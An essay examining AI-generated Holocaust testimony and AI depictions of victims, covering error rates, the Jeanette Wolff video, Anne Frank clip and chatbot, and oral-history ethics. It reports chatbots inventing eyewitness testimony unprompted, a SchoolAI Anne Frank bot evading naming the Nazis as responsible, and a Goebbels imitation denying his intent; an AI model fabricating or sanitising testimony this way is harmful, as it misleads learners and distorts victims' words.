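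A 2% error rate would mean far fewer errors than in the 2015 Gutter prototype, which played an unsuitable clip for at least a tenth of the remarks in its test. But a wrong clip is still something Gutter said, and it is often obviously off topic. An invented answer such as "I kept it for as long as I could" fits the question perfectly, so a listener is less likely to notice that the witness never said it.

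Researchers have yet to establish the rate for real systems. Brenner (2026), in *Team led by Todd Presner receives $308,000 grant*, describes a three-year project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that will track how Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT answer questions about the Holocaust over time. One of its aims, still at the planning stage in March 2026, is to test how far retrieval augmented generation, which points a model to authoritative sources before it answers, makes the answers reliably more accurate.

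Even a good result there would not show how accurate the replies are for a particular survivor. To find out, a museum would have to compare each sentence in a sample of replies with her interview. The checkers would need about 150 replies in a row without an unsupported detail to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, and about 6,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.05%. They would have to start again whenever the developers changed the model.

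### What models tend to write

The way models tell stories can also distort testimony. Presner's lab at UCLA published its analysis in *Uncritical Fabulation and Holocaust Vibe* (2026) and summarized the findings for Lee and colleagues. The lab found that models often describe well-documented events correctly but also omit or play down important information, and what they omit varies unpredictably. They turn atrocities into stories of redemption that end with a lesson, avoid politically charged words, and reduce complicated histories to stereotypes. Phrases such as "humanity's darkest chapter" and "beacon of hope" recur. Where a model lacks material, it may make up plausible names, accounts and explanations.

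The lab calls the outcome "history as vibe", meaning text that sounds right and authoritative but has no grounding in evidence. A model with these habits would tend to end the story of the platform with something about hope or resilience, whereas Rosa, on the tape, goes on to the barracks.

In that summary the lab gives no frequency for any of these tendencies, but an older audit measured one of them. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examined what ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Conference notes on snurb.info date what appears to be the same audit to September 2023. ChatGPT generally included a moralising statement in 40% to 50% of its answers, and even on a single topic about half of them had one. Bard did so in over 80% of its answers to English prompts about particular atrocities against Poles, but about a quarter as often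 when the prompts were in Russian. Today's models are very different, so the percentages are of historical interest. The unevenness is still useful for museums to know about, because staff who tested a system only in English would not have discovered how it moralised in Russian.

Presner's lab gives a statistical explanation for the sameness, which is that a model that predicts likely text drifts towards the middle of what people have already written. This explains the stock phrases well but the optimism less convincingly, since much writing about the Holocaust is bleak. The optimism probably comes partly from a later stage of training, in which companies reward replies that people rate as helpful and inoffensive. If so, developers could reduce it by training the model differently, though they would then have to decide how bleak Rosa should sound.

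A model that writes the answers can also invent facts. UNESCO's *AI and the Holocaust* (2024) put this first among its five concerns. Kozlovski and Makhortykh cite earlier tests in which chatbots made up eyewitness testimony about the Holocaust without being asked.

### Eva Kor and the average survivor

Eva Kor was ten when the Nazis deported her family from Romania to Auschwitz. Josef Mengele used her and her sister Miriam in his experiments, and only the two girls survived from their family. On 27 January 1995, fifty years after the camp's liberation, Kor stood by the ruins of the gas chambers with Hans Münch, a doctor who had worked alongside Mengele. Münch signed a statement about how the gas chambers had operated. Kor read out and signed a declaration that included the words "In my own name, I forgive all Nazis". Other survivors objected strongly, and her position remains controversial.

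Kozlovski and Makhortykh use Kor to show what a model may do to an unusual witness. Suppose that three in every hundred survivors in a model's training data spoke of forgiving the perpetrators. If visitors ask a generated survivor about forgiveness and the software always picks the most likely position, none of them will hear Kor's. If it picks positions in proportion to how common they are, about three visitors in a hundred will hear the view that Kor herself would have given to all of them.

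Developers can correct for this by retrieving passages from Kor's own interviews or training the model more heavily on them. That should work for a direct question about forgiveness, but other questions are harder. Kor also spoke of anger, resentment and sorrow, and Kozlovski and Makhortykh point out that a duplicate that kept returning to forgiveness would turn her into a caricature. She forgave the Nazis in her own name for what they had done, and no one can infer from that what she would have thought about the killers in Rwanda. A model asked about them might extend her forgiveness to them anyway, though she never mentioned them or claimed to speak for their victims.

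Kor recorded an interview for Dimensions in Testimony in 2016, three years before she died. Visitors may find the fallback clips unsatisfying, but the clips don't extend her views beyond the limits she set.

Many other unusual witnesses are missing from the training material. Abigail Potter of the Library of Congress writes in the essays edited by Lee and colleagues that large libraries have typically put less than 10% of their holdings online, and that the share for archives and museums is smaller. Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, gives an example from another part of the war. He teaches Japanese history with a paragraph from the diary of a sixteen-year-old schoolgirl, written during the Battle of Saipan in 1944. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and he translated the excerpt himself because it isn't online. A chatbot trained on web pages could convincingly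 imitate a Japanese schoolgirl of 1944, but it would have to base the imitation on material from other people.

### Speaking for the murdered

The problem becomes circular when a model composes testimony for someone who left none. The model's most relevant source for Rosa's brother Emil is Rosa. She said she had his cap in her hand, so the model might have Emil say, "I gave my sister my cap." A pupil who hears both will think two witnesses agree about the cap, when the model based Emil's account on Rosa's.

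Generating more testimonies teaches us nothing new about the dead. Suppose that 70 of 100 survivors of a camp mention hunger first when they describe it. If a model follows those proportions when it generates accounts for a thousand of the dead, about 700 will mention hunger first. If it always uses the most likely opening, all of them will. Either way, the thousand accounts sound like far more evidence than the hundred interviews they are based on. If the generated accounts are published online, developers may train later models on them, which would count the same hundred interviews again.

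Survivors' accounts are also unrepresentative, because those who died had often been through something else. The SS sent most of the Jews who arrived at Auschwitz straight to the gas chambers. Almost the only survivors who could describe what happened there were members of the Sonderkommando, prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria. For most of the people killed there, a model would have to construct the last hour from the words of people who had not been through it. Kozlovski and Makhortykh note that fine-tuning might make such generated accounts less generic, but they question whether anyone should produce them at all, since what the dead would have said cannot be recovered.

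Gabor Mihaly Toth's project *Let Them Speak* represents the murdered without writing anything for them. Toth set out to build "an anthology of testimonial fragments that represents the experience of voiceless victims". His software groups passages from existing testimonies by similar meaning, so readers can see many survivors describing the same form of suffering. It seems reasonable to infer that people who died went through it too, and readers make that inference knowingly, from survivors' actual words. The anthology does not correct the bias towards those who lived, but it also does not hide that bias by writing testimony for the dead.

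### Last letters

Some of the murdered left written words. In a 2026 article in the journal *AI & Society*, Yael Hacohen of Tel Aviv University used three objects to test whether a program would only make such writing legible. NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language news report *Использование ИИ может привести к потерям при архивировании свидетельств жертв Холокоста* (2026) describes how she put images of the objects through the steps an archive might use. Software cleaned up each image, and a program called Transkribus read the handwriting. After a correction stage, Anthropic's model Claude translated the text and wrote a catalogue description.

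One object was an illustrated poem by Eva Schulzová, whom the Nazis had deported to the Terezín ghetto at the age of ten. Around 1943, she wrote in pencil about a night in the camp and ended by asking how many more such nights there would be. She died in Auschwitz. Transkribus transcribed the faint last lines poorly, and its errors were concentrated in the words that tie the poem to Terezín. Even an accurate transcript separated her verses from her drawings.

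Another was a pair of clay tablets from September 1943, when the Germans were liquidating the Kovno ghetto. The writer Eliezer Heiman had scratched his family's names into them in Hebrew. The software couldn't tell the letters from cracks, shadows and soot. The burn marks come from the fire that destroyed the hiding place and killed the people in it, but a clean-up program treats soot as dirt.

The third was a scrap of cloth on which Sal Bramson, a 25-year-old from Amsterdam, drew his prison cell in January 1943, with captions in Dutch. It reached his mother hidden in the collar of a shirt he had sent out for washing. A catalogue entry that gives only the translated captions lists what was in the cell but omits that a son was showing his mother how he lived.

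Hacohen chose these objects for their complexity, not as a representative sample, according to Yogev Israeli's Hebrew-language report on the study, *האתגר של זיכרון השואה בעידן הבינה המלאכותית* (2026). An ordinary typed letter would probably lose much less, and the study does not show how often archives face cases as hard as hers. It does show that the losses can start before a language model writes anything. Hacohen wants archives to keep each transcript linked to the object, record every change made in processing, and mark doubtful readings. Otherwise, a developer who builds a chatbot from the cleaned-up text would have no way to know about the burn marks.

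### The case for generation

The strongest argument for a generative system is that people have questions the recordings don't answer. When a visitor asked Gutter why prisoners had to carry heavy stones, his recording had no reply. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that a duplicate could use historical sources to comment on such things and give fewer irrelevant answers than a clip player does. A current model with good sources could often do this well, but it would not need Gutter's voice. A separate narrator could explain what historians know about the labour camp and then return the visitor to the recording. Only questions about Gutter's own thoughts and feelings require an answer in his name, and historical sources can't answer those.

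Translation is easier to justify, because the program is conveying something the survivor did say. Almost nobody can follow more than a few of the languages in the Shoah Foundation's collection. Subtitles would let a pupil in Manchester hear Rosa's Polish and read the English, while a cloned voice would help a small child or a blind visitor who can't read subtitles. Hacohen also thinks that AI can open Holocaust testimony to new generations, despite what her three objects lost.

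Generation could also help witnesses who left only text. Kozlovski and Makhortykh name Joseph Wulf and Primo Levi among older survivors whose accounts differ markedly from those of people who were children at the time. A synthetic voice reading Levi's own pages would add an interpretation, as an actor's would, without changing the words. Amy Kurzweil had a more personal reason for building a chatbot from her grandfather Fred's papers. The Times of Israel's *Resurrection or distortion?* reports that she never met him and wondered whether 600 pages of his letters, lectures and other writings could let her get to know and even love him.

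*Critical Confabulation* (2025) goes further and proposes a use for invention. It builds on the scholar Saidiya Hartman's "critical fabulation", a way of writing about people whom the archives barely record, in which the author imagines what might have happened within the limits of the evidence. In the proposed system, a language model looks for gaps in a large archive and writes several possible accounts for each one, constrained by the surrounding documents, for scholars to consider. For Emil, it might suggest that the guards sent him to another barracks, that they put him on a transport to a different camp before he died, or that he fell ill within weeks. It might also list the documents that make each version possible. A historian could use the list to decide which records to look for next.

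## Which victims and survivors have been made to speak, and what happened?

A historian can consider several versions of Emil's last weeks, but a film or a talking portrait can show only one. In DW's *Fact check* (2026), an article from Germany's international broadcaster about AI-made historical videos, the historian Jürgen Zimmerer warns that each picture of a scene "excludes other possible interpretations". A political party, memorial organisations, a software company and individual artists have all published such pictures or imitations of real victims, and each had to decide how someone who could not object should look, move or talk.

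### Jeanette Wolff, fifty years after her death

In 2026 Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) presented a video in which Jeanette Wolff, one of its former members of parliament, appears to speak. Wolff, born in 1888, was active in local SPD politics before the Nazis took power. In January 1942 they deported her to the Riga ghetto. She survived the ghetto and the camps at Kaiserwald and Stutthof, but her husband and two of her three daughters were murdered. She sat in the West German parliament from 1952 to 1961 and died in 1976.

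*ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?* (Ginsburg, 2026), an essay for the weekly *Die Zeit*, describes the woman on the screen as sitting rigidly with her hands folded and speaking in an almost ghostly calm voice. She introduces herself as the only female concentration camp survivor ever to enter the Bundestag, the German parliament, then gives her name and says that she lost nearly her whole family in the Holocaust.

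The real Wolff would hardly have put it this way. She had no basis for saying "ever", since she could not have known who would enter the Bundestag after 1976. "Holocaust" only became an everyday word in German in January 1979, when West German television showed the American series of that name. Neither problem makes the sentences false, and she did lose most of her family. But they read like a museum caption with "she" changed to "I", so pupils hear the way Germans talk about the Holocaust now attributed to someone who talked about it differently.

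Wolff's own words are easy to find. A Bundestag catalogue quotes her telling the chamber, speaking "for us" who had been in the camps, that barbed wire must never again surround people. The generated Wolff speaks only of herself, and her distinction is that she is the only one. A single quotation is weak evidence, but it fits the historian Hanna Yablonka's observation that survivors in the early years said "we". Wolff also published an account of the camps soon after the war, *Sadismus oder Wahnsinn* ("Sadism or Madness"), which the SPD could have had an actor read from.

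The film also adds a movement to her body. Ginsburg noticed that two of the animated figure's fingers kept twitching back, which looks like nerves but is probably a fault in the animation.

In an essay, Ginsburg calls the whole project a sacrilege. A caption beside Wolff's photograph contrasts a real person "full of contradictions" with a clone that produces fashionable phrases. This complaint has some merit, since Wolff was both a religious Jew and a socialist politician. Her posthumous memoir is called *Mit Bibel und Bebel*, after the Bible and August Bebel, a founder of the SPD. A human scriptwriter would also find it hard to fit such a life into a short video, but AI made it possible for Wolff to appear to deliver the simplified version herself.

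An AI-written summary above the essay in *Die Zeit* says that the video contains historical errors, that reactions ranged from outrage to tearful comments, and that the SPD disregarded the EU's AI Act. The summary is weak evidence for these claims, and the newspaper warns that its summaries can contain mistakes. Ginsburg's own account of the opening lines is much more reliable. He adds that other institutions are also planning avatars of witnesses, and he traces the idea to at least 2012, when the murdered rapper Tupac Shakur "performed" at a concert as a so-called hologram.

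### Anne Frank at her desk

The World Jewish Congress, which represents Jewish communities around the world, took more care to keep its subject silent. On 12 June 2025, what would have been Anne Frank's 96th birthday, it posted a 23-second clip made with AI. Axelrod's *Is AI Enhancing or Denigrating Holocaust Content?* describes a girl at a desk who smiles, looks down and begins to write in a notebook.

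Only one genuine film of Anne Frank is known, and it shows her for a few seconds, looking out of a window in Amsterdam. It has more than six million views on YouTube, according to Ynetnews' *Holocaust memory in the age of AI*. The generated clip shows her for longer than the real film does. No photographs of her survive from the two years in hiding, when she wrote most of her diary, so any video of her writing it has to be a reconstruction.

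Cory Weiss, who directs the organisation's communications strategy and worked on the clip, told Axelrod that the aim was to make people pause while scrolling. His team used images in the public domain. He thought making them speak, or changing their context, "would be crossing a line", and he described the clip as a one-off.

The clip achieved its stated purpose of getting attention. The post drew around 16,000 reactions, nearly 800 comments and 2,000 shares, though people also comment on things they dislike. A survivor's daughter found it incredible that anyone could animate these photographs, and another commenter was stirred to see Anne Frank "in 'real life'". Someone else called it disgusting and wrote that Frank deserved better.

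The Anne Frank Fonds, the Swiss foundation that looks after her legacy, objected more to how the clip might be understood in the future than to its content. Yves Kugelmann, a board member, told Axelrod that the footage would stay online, and that in ten years nobody would know which film was real and which was invented. Kugelmann does not oppose depicting Frank. He co-produced a 2021 film based on the diary, but it used conventional animation, which viewers won't mistake for real footage.

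Weiss replied that most people are smart enough to recognise a fake. He had in mind a malicious one, in which Anne Frank announces that she never existed. He is probably right about that, because her words would show that the clip was fake. But his own team's clip shows an ordinary girl doing what everyone knows Anne Frank did, so a viewer who sees a copy without the accompanying post has little reason to doubt it. It will also circulate among the anonymous, click-driven fakes that German memorials protested against in KZ-Gedenkstätte Dachau's *Open letter* (2026).

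A video from the Pacific war illustrates Kugelmann's worry. DW examined the video, which was generated from Joe Rosenthal's 1945 photograph of American soldiers raising a flag on Iwo Jima. A marine, Bill Genaust, filmed the flag-raising in colour from close to where Rosenthal stood, but DW's article states that no authentic footage of the moment exists. If fact-checkers can debunk the fake and still miss the real film, a casual viewer has little chance of knowing about it. Roland Meyer, a media researcher whom DW interviewed, fears that large numbers of fakes, made to suit what people expect to see, could similarly displace authentic documents of the Nazi era.

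The World Jewish Congress had already accepted a similar argument on another project. Yfat Barak-Cheney, who runs its technology institute, told Axelrod about the making of *Tell Me, Inge …*, an interactive interview with the survivor Inge Auerbacher that works much like Dimensions in Testimony. The partners were Meta, the company StoryFile, the Claims Conference and UNESCO. Auerbacher knows German and English, and the team decided not to make her appear to speak any other language because someone could later "call the whole interview fake", Barak-Cheney said.

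That rule is strict, since a translation would at least have conveyed something Auerbacher said, while the Anne Frank clip conveys nothing Frank said or did on film. The difference is defensible, because doubt about one short clip doesn't discredit a long interview the way doubt about the interview's own soundtrack might. But deniers have attacked the diary for decades, so experimenting with an invented film of its author writing could do harm.

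Ynetnews gives the best reason for wanting such a clip, which is that a still photograph gives viewers no sense of what came before or after, while motion "fills in the gaps". This is true of the film from the window, but in an animated photograph a model has only guessed what came after, so viewers still don't know what happened.

### Anne Frank as a chatbot

Companies have been less cautious than the World Jewish Congress about inventing words for Anne Frank. SchoolAI, an American company that sells classroom chatbots, offered one that answered as her. In January 2025 Henrik Schönemann, a historian in Berlin, asked it who was responsible for her death and posted the exchange online. The reply moved away from blame to what people can learn from the past. Schönemann, who compared the product to grave-robbing, asked further but got no straightforward statement that the Nazis were responsible.

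The answer also fails as an imitation of Anne Frank. On 9 October 1942, when she was thirteen, she wrote that her Jewish friends were being taken away in droves and that English radio was reporting gassings. She was willing to assign blame, writing in the same entry that there were no greater enemies in the world than the Germans and the Jews. A program that only quoted her could have used this passage, so the failure was not due to a lack of evidence.

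A likelier cause is the preference for harmony and lessons that Presner's lab found in models' writing about the Holocaust, perhaps strengthened by instructions to keep a school product inoffensive. Anne Frank's public image encourages the same preference. Her best-known line, which Ynetnews also quotes, is that people "are really good at heart". A few sentences later in the same July 1944 entry, she writes of hearing the approaching thunder that will destroy her and the others too. People don't usually quote that later sentence, so a version of Anne Frank built from popular quotations will lack it.

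Schönemann's question has a further difficulty because the diary stops on 1 August 1944, three days before the arrest. Anne Frank died in Bergen-Belsen early the next year and left no account of the camps. Other prisoners who met her there described her later, so a chatbot that talks about Bergen-Belsen as "I" attributes their memories, or those of strangers, to her. In this respect it has no better basis than a model that speaks for Emil. The problem is less obvious with Anne Frank because her diary covers most of what pupils ask about.

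One historian's exchange can't show how often the chatbot imitating a murdered girl avoided accusing anyone, and a newer model might do much better. But the question was very basic, and a teacher would expect pupils to ask it. In 2023, an app called Historical Figures had similarly excused a leading perpetrator. According to UNESCO's 2024 paper on AI and the Holocaust, its imitation of Goebbels denied that he had intended the Holocaust and claimed that he had tried to prevent violence against Jews.

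Hobbyists can make their own versions as well, and Ynetnews reports that whole TikTok accounts now consist of synthetic Anne Franks.

### Pictures made with survivors and communities

Some makers consulted the community concerned before going ahead. The city of Fulda in central Germany contributed to *Living Traces*, a travelling exhibition with portraits of twelve local Jewish people. Its online part includes short AI animations based on prewar photographs. Anja Listmann, the city's commissioner for Jewish life, had the idea and first consulted the Jewish community. She told Axelrod that the careful use of AI let visitors "feel a real connection".

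Consultation has some value here because a present-day community can say whether the animations offend it and whether it wants its predecessors shown this way, but it cannot say how a man photographed in the 1920s moved his head. The Anne Frank clip has the same weakness. It matters less in the animations because the people are not famous, nobody has invented speech for them, and the exhibition presents them alongside their biographies.

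The Israeli charity Chasdei Naomi collected stories from survivors, and the image generator Midjourney turned their descriptions into pictures for an exhibition. Ynetnews reports that one woman recognised her mother's face in a picture made only from her own description. Another, who had lost her younger sister, remembered a bloodstained coat, and the program made an image of it.

These are the most moving results in any of the cases, and the permission is the clearest, because the survivors were alive, took part and could reject a picture. It is less clear what a survivor's recognition of a face proves. A verbal description leaves most of a face unspecified, so the resemblance was partly luck, partly selection if anyone ran the program more than once, and partly the survivor's wish to see the person again. Her reaction was still real, but she may later find it hard to distinguish the face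 she remembered from the one on the wall, and nobody else can help her do so if she has no photograph.

A living survivor can also correct a more ordinary error in generated images. Ynetnews reports that between 60% and 80% of the pictures that image generators return for "Holocaust" show Auschwitz-Birkenau. A woman who was in a ghetto in Ukraine can point out that it had no gate like the one at Auschwitz-Birkenau. After her death, visitors will have to trust that someone asked her what the ghetto looked like.

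Other artists work without such a check. Weiss told Axelrod about an Instagram animation of ghostly children rising from the iron shoes on the Danube bank in Budapest, a memorial to Jews shot there in 1944 and 1945. It made him stop, but he was not sure it was right and said he would want to hear from the city's Jewish community before endorsing it. The figures are recognisably ghosts and represent no particular person, so there is much less they can mislead viewers about than there is with a talking Jeanette Wolff.

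### Argentina's stolen grandchildren

During Argentina's dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, the military took around 500 babies and small children from prisoners it then killed, and gave many of the children to families close to the regime. The Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo have spent almost fifty years looking for them and have identified more than 130. The others are now in their late forties or older, and most presumably don't know who their parents were.

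In 2023 Santiago Barros, who works in advertising in Buenos Aires, began posting pictures of what the children taken from Argentina's disappeared might look like as adults. He posted them on an Instagram account called *IAbuelas*, which combines the Spanish initials for AI with the word for grandmothers. He used Midjourney to combine photographs of a disappeared mother and father from the public archive of the Grandmothers of Plaza de Mayo, then aged the result. He hoped that someone with doubts about their origins would see a face and come forward.

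This is a very weak way to predict what a child would look like. A child's face is not an average of the parents' faces, and full siblings can look quite different. The program usually returns four pictures for each request, so a person has to choose one. Someone who looks nothing like the chosen picture might wrongly conclude that they cannot be that couple's child.

The Grandmothers welcomed the attention but pointed out that only a DNA comparison can establish who someone is. Argentina has had a national genetic data bank for this purpose since 1987, which makes Barros's project safer than its method suggests. A picture serves its purpose if it prompts someone to ask for a test, even if it is inaccurate. If that person is not a match, the test will show it, with little harm to the family's search. The survivor in Israel has no comparable way to check whether the program portrayed her mother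 accurately.

### The smiles at Tuol Sleng

Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge held well over ten thousand people at S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh, and killed almost all of them. Guards photographed the prisoners when they arrived. The portraits now hang in the Tuol Sleng Genocide Museum, on the site of the prison, and for many families they are the last trace of a relative.

In April 2021 the online magazine *Vice* published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish artist who colourised old photographs, together with his versions of some of the portraits. Several of the prisoners in his versions were smiling. Loughrey talked about the smiles as if they were in the originals and suggested that nerves might explain them. Readers compared his versions with the museum's photographs and saw that the prisoners had not smiled and that he had changed their faces.

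This case involved digital retouching, not language models, but it is the clearest case of harm in the group because the originals survive for comparison. The guards' photographs, including the expressions in them, are evidence of a crime. Adding a smile changes what a viewer believes about the moment the photograph was taken. Loughrey then gave a psychological explanation for smiles that had never happened, which a careless historian could have repeated.

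Relatives of one man said the article also gave him the wrong name and an invented life story. Cambodia's culture ministry said the pictures harmed the victims' dignity and violated the museum's rights as the photographs' custodian, and threatened legal action. *Vice* took the article down within days. It said Loughrey had manipulated the portraits "beyond colorization" and the piece had not met its editorial standards.

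The reaction to the altered Cambodian portraits was much faster and more united than the reaction to the Anne Frank clip, although both cases involved altering photographs of victims. The World Jewish Congress did not hide its use of AI, while readers of *Vice* thought they were looking at restored originals. The original Cambodian portraits were also already public and well known, so people could compare them with the altered versions. Nobody could have done this with an obscure photograph from a family album.

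| Case | Made from | Permission | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeanette Wolff video, SPD | Her likeness, with lines in present-day wording | None from Wolff, who died in 1976 | *Die Zeit*'s AI-written summary says the SPD ignored EU AI rules | Ginsburg condemned it as sacrilege |
| Anne Frank clip, World Jewish Congress | Public-domain images | None from Anne Frank; the makers relied on the public domain | Makers open about using AI; copies may lose the context | Wide attention; the Anne Frank Fonds objected |
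| Anne Frank chatbot, SchoolAI | A language model answering in her name | None from Anne Frank | Sold as a chatbot | A historian published its evasive reply |
| *Living Traces*, Fulda | Pre-war photographs | Jewish community consulted | Organisers open about using AI | Online part of a travelling exhibition |
| Chasdei Naomi exhibition | Living survivors' descriptions | Survivors took part | Presented as AI images | One survivor recognised her mother |
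| *IAbuelas*, Argentina | Photographs of disappeared parents | Public archive; the children are unidentified | Presented as AI images | Grandmothers welcomed the attention and pointed to DNA tests |
| Tuol Sleng portraits, *Vice* | Prison photographs | Ministry said the museum's rights were violated | Presented as colourised; smiles not disclosed | *Vice* withdrew the article |

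## What makes a testimony authentic?

Readers could show that the smiles at Tuol Sleng were false because the museum still had the original photographs the guards took. An answer a model writes for a dead survivor usually has no original to compare it with, so anyone who objects to it needs an account of what a testimony is. Oral historians, who record people's memories for archives, have been arguing about this since the 1960s.

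### Rules written for recordings

The Oral History Association is the main American body for oral history. Its *OHA Core Principles* (2025) treats an oral history as a collaboration between an interviewer and a narrator, the person being interviewed. The interviewer prepares the questions, and the narrator decides what is relevant or appropriate to share. Anyone who wants to use an archived interview beyond its original purpose needs permission from both.

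Under the Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2025), narrators should be able to review an interview before its release. They can delete passages, correct mistakes, add explanations or keep the interview closed. Once it is released, researchers should have access to the whole interview, and anyone who uses it should remain "true to the words and meanings offered by the narrator". Users may reach conclusions that differ from the narrator's, provided they cite their evidence.

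So only narrators may change the record, and anyone else who interprets it must do so in their own name. A historian may write that Rosa Lindner, the invented survivor, probably lost her brother's cap within hours of reaching Auschwitz, but a program may not have Rosa say she kept it as long as she could. Others may still speak her words. The association expects interviewers to warn narrators that others may use their interviews in many ways, including in plays, operas and ballets.

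Neither document mentions AI. The association has discussed it, but mostly in terms of how to handle existing interviews. The Oral History Association's *AI Symposium Program* (2024) lists a talk on whether to put narratives "in the vault" to protect them. In the association's *Author Interview* (2026), Douglas Boyd of the University of Kentucky explains that he made his new SpeakEZ system closed so that nobody uses its interviews for machine learning. The British and Irish *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* cover preparing collections for tasks such as description and finding sensitive content. A museum that wants a rule on invented answers has to derive it from principles that oral historians wrote for recordings.

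For its Dimensions in Testimony interviews, the USC Shoah Foundation takes care after filming "to not edit, alter, manipulate, or censor any response", which it describes as a promise to the interviewees and their families. Its agreements with museums require them to present the interviews as intended. The foundation could not keep this promise if it used a system that writes new answers, but the rule is the foundation's own and applies only to this project.

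The 2023 recommendations by Walden and Marrison are more permissive. They summarise a range of opinions from workshops with twenty archivists, scholars and educators, including staff from the Shoah Foundation and Yale's Fortunoff archive, without claiming a consensus. One of the seven recommendations is that institutions avoid absolute rules about how other people may reuse testimony, and instead write guidelines with survivors, descendants, filmmakers and ordinary users. This is compatible with the foundation's promise, which concerns what its own staff do to a recording. Another recommendation is to set up a working group on how machine learning could improve learning from testimony without undermining its integrity.

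### Silences and mistakes

Oral historians once thought of interviews mainly as a source of facts. Sherna Berger Gluck, in her introduction to the Oral History Association's *OHA Principles and Best Practices* (2025), writes that the founders took objectivity for granted in their 1968 guidelines. The association did not recognise interviews as interactive and subjective in its standards until 1990.

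Errors in testimony were part of the reason for the change. In *The Death of Luigi Trastulli* (1991), the Italian oral historian Alessandro Portelli wrote about a young steelworker whom police killed in Terni in 1949, during a protest against Italy's joining NATO. Many of the people he interviewed placed the death in 1953, during street fighting over mass layoffs. Portelli saw in this shared mistake how the town had made sense of the death, by moving it to a time when the workers fought back. If he had corrected the date in the transcripts, he would have made the chronology accurate but lost this evidence.

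In *Testimony* (1992), written with Shoshana Felman, Dori Laub, the psychiatrist who helped found the Yale archive, describes a survivor who said she had seen four chimneys explode during the prisoners' uprising at Auschwitz in October 1944. Historians at a conference objected that the prisoners had destroyed only one, and that an inaccurate account would help deniers discredit everything. Laub answered that the survivor was testifying to an armed Jewish revolt, which had seemed impossible in Auschwitz, and that this mattered more than the number of chimneys.

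The historians were right that the survivor's account is poor evidence for how many chimneys the prisoners destroyed, and Laub was right that it is good evidence for what the revolt meant to someone who saw it. A museum can play the clip and display the correct number beside it. If the museum edited the clip so that she said "one", visitors would learn a fact they could read elsewhere but lose her own account of what the revolt meant to her.

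Silences also matter to a testimony's authenticity. Participants in Walden and Marrison's workshops noted that people who hear a whole testimony also hear stuttering, pauses, changes of emotion and jumps between past and present. They accepted that a cleaned-up version might suit researchers who only want the content, though it would weaken the record's provenance and be less useful to anyone studying trauma. Digital archives can keep both versions.

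A model can imitate all of this, including the hesitations and an eleven-second pause like Rosa's after she mentions the cap. But Rosa's pause is worth keeping because something made her stop. If a generated survivor mistakenly talks about four chimneys, historians can learn about the model's training data from the mistake, but not about Auschwitz.

### Why the interviewer belongs in the record

In *Holocaust Testimonies* (1991), the literary scholar Lawrence Langer describes a taped interview with a survivor he calls Hanna F. When an interviewer told her she had survived because she was so plucky, she said no, it was sheer stupidity, and the interviewers laughed and talked over her. Because the tape includes their side of the conversation, viewers can see that she was refusing to go along with their attempt to turn her survival into a story of courage. Her remark alone would look like an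 odd thing to volunteer.

If a visitor gave an AI-generated version of Hanna F. the same compliment, a model with the tendency toward uplift that Presner's lab describes might well produce a reply that accepts it.

The Shoah Foundation's promise doesn't cover the interviewer's questions, which staff remove while leaving the answers unaltered. Walden and Marrison report that some survivors grew irritated when crews asked them standard questions, such as "were there toys in the camp?", at the end of a long day, and replied sarcastically. A child in a museum might ask the same question in good faith and get the sarcastic reply, with no sign that the survivor was tired and irritated.

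### The strict argument

Papier quotes Laub's view that what ultimately matters in witnessing is more than information. It is also "the experience itself of living through testimony, of giving testimony". People who hold that only a witness can testify start from a similar thought, that testimony is something a person does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To testify about an event is to tell others about it as someone who was there, and to answer for what one tells them.
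2. Nobody who was there tells visitors a newly generated sentence or answers for it.
3. Therefore a newly generated sentence is not testimony, even if it happens to be true.

The case of Binjamin Wilkomirski shows why it matters that a witness was there. His *Fragments*, published in 1995 as a memoir of his early childhood in the camps, won prizes and moved many readers, including survivors. In 1998 the Swiss journalist Daniel Ganzfried revealed that the author had spent the war in Switzerland, and a historian's investigation confirmed it. Although the text was unchanged and much of what it described had happened to someone, the book was no longer testimony, and its German publisher withdrew it.

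The other half of the definition is what philosophers call assurance. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who tells you something does more than supply evidence. If she tells you she is afraid, she takes responsibility for its being true, which she doesn't do if you only infer it from her shaking hands. You can then ask her what she means, or complain if she misled you. Rosa gave this assurance when she said in 1996 that they took Emil away, but nobody ever gave it for the claim that she called his name on the platform. She can't answer questions about her statement now, but the tape preserves the occasion when she could.

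This also counts against a mismatched clip, since Rosa vouched for her story about the school friend only as a story about the friend.

The UCLA lab, in the essays edited by Lee and colleagues, contrasts historians, who answer to their profession and have responsibilities to the dead, with models that are accountable to no one. This contrast is too strong if a museum checks the system and takes the blame for its errors. But the museum can take responsibility for its generated survivor's replies only as it would for a text on the wall. It could not tell a pupil how it knows that Rosa called out.

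Testimony can be authentic even if the witness didn't choose the words. Lawyers routinely draft affidavits, and a witness who reads one and swears to it adopts it as her own testimony. If Rosa were alive, a model could draft replies from her interviews, and she could strike out the sentence about keeping the cap and approve the rest. The replies she approved would be testimony even on the strict view.

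For *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was then alive, and mixed four of its answers to each question with one of his own. Experts on Dennett picked out his answer only about half the time. Dennett thought some of the model's answers were nonsense but said he would endorse a few of the best. Those few became his when he agreed to them, while the rest remained imitations, including those the experts had mistaken for his.

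Primo Levi wrote in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) that survivors were not the true witnesses, because those who had been through the worst had not come back, and that survivors spoke for them by proxy. His work seems to offer a precedent for speaking for the dead, though he did so as himself, an Auschwitz survivor, and not in the voice of someone who had been murdered. Readers who thought he was wrong about the dead could tell him so.

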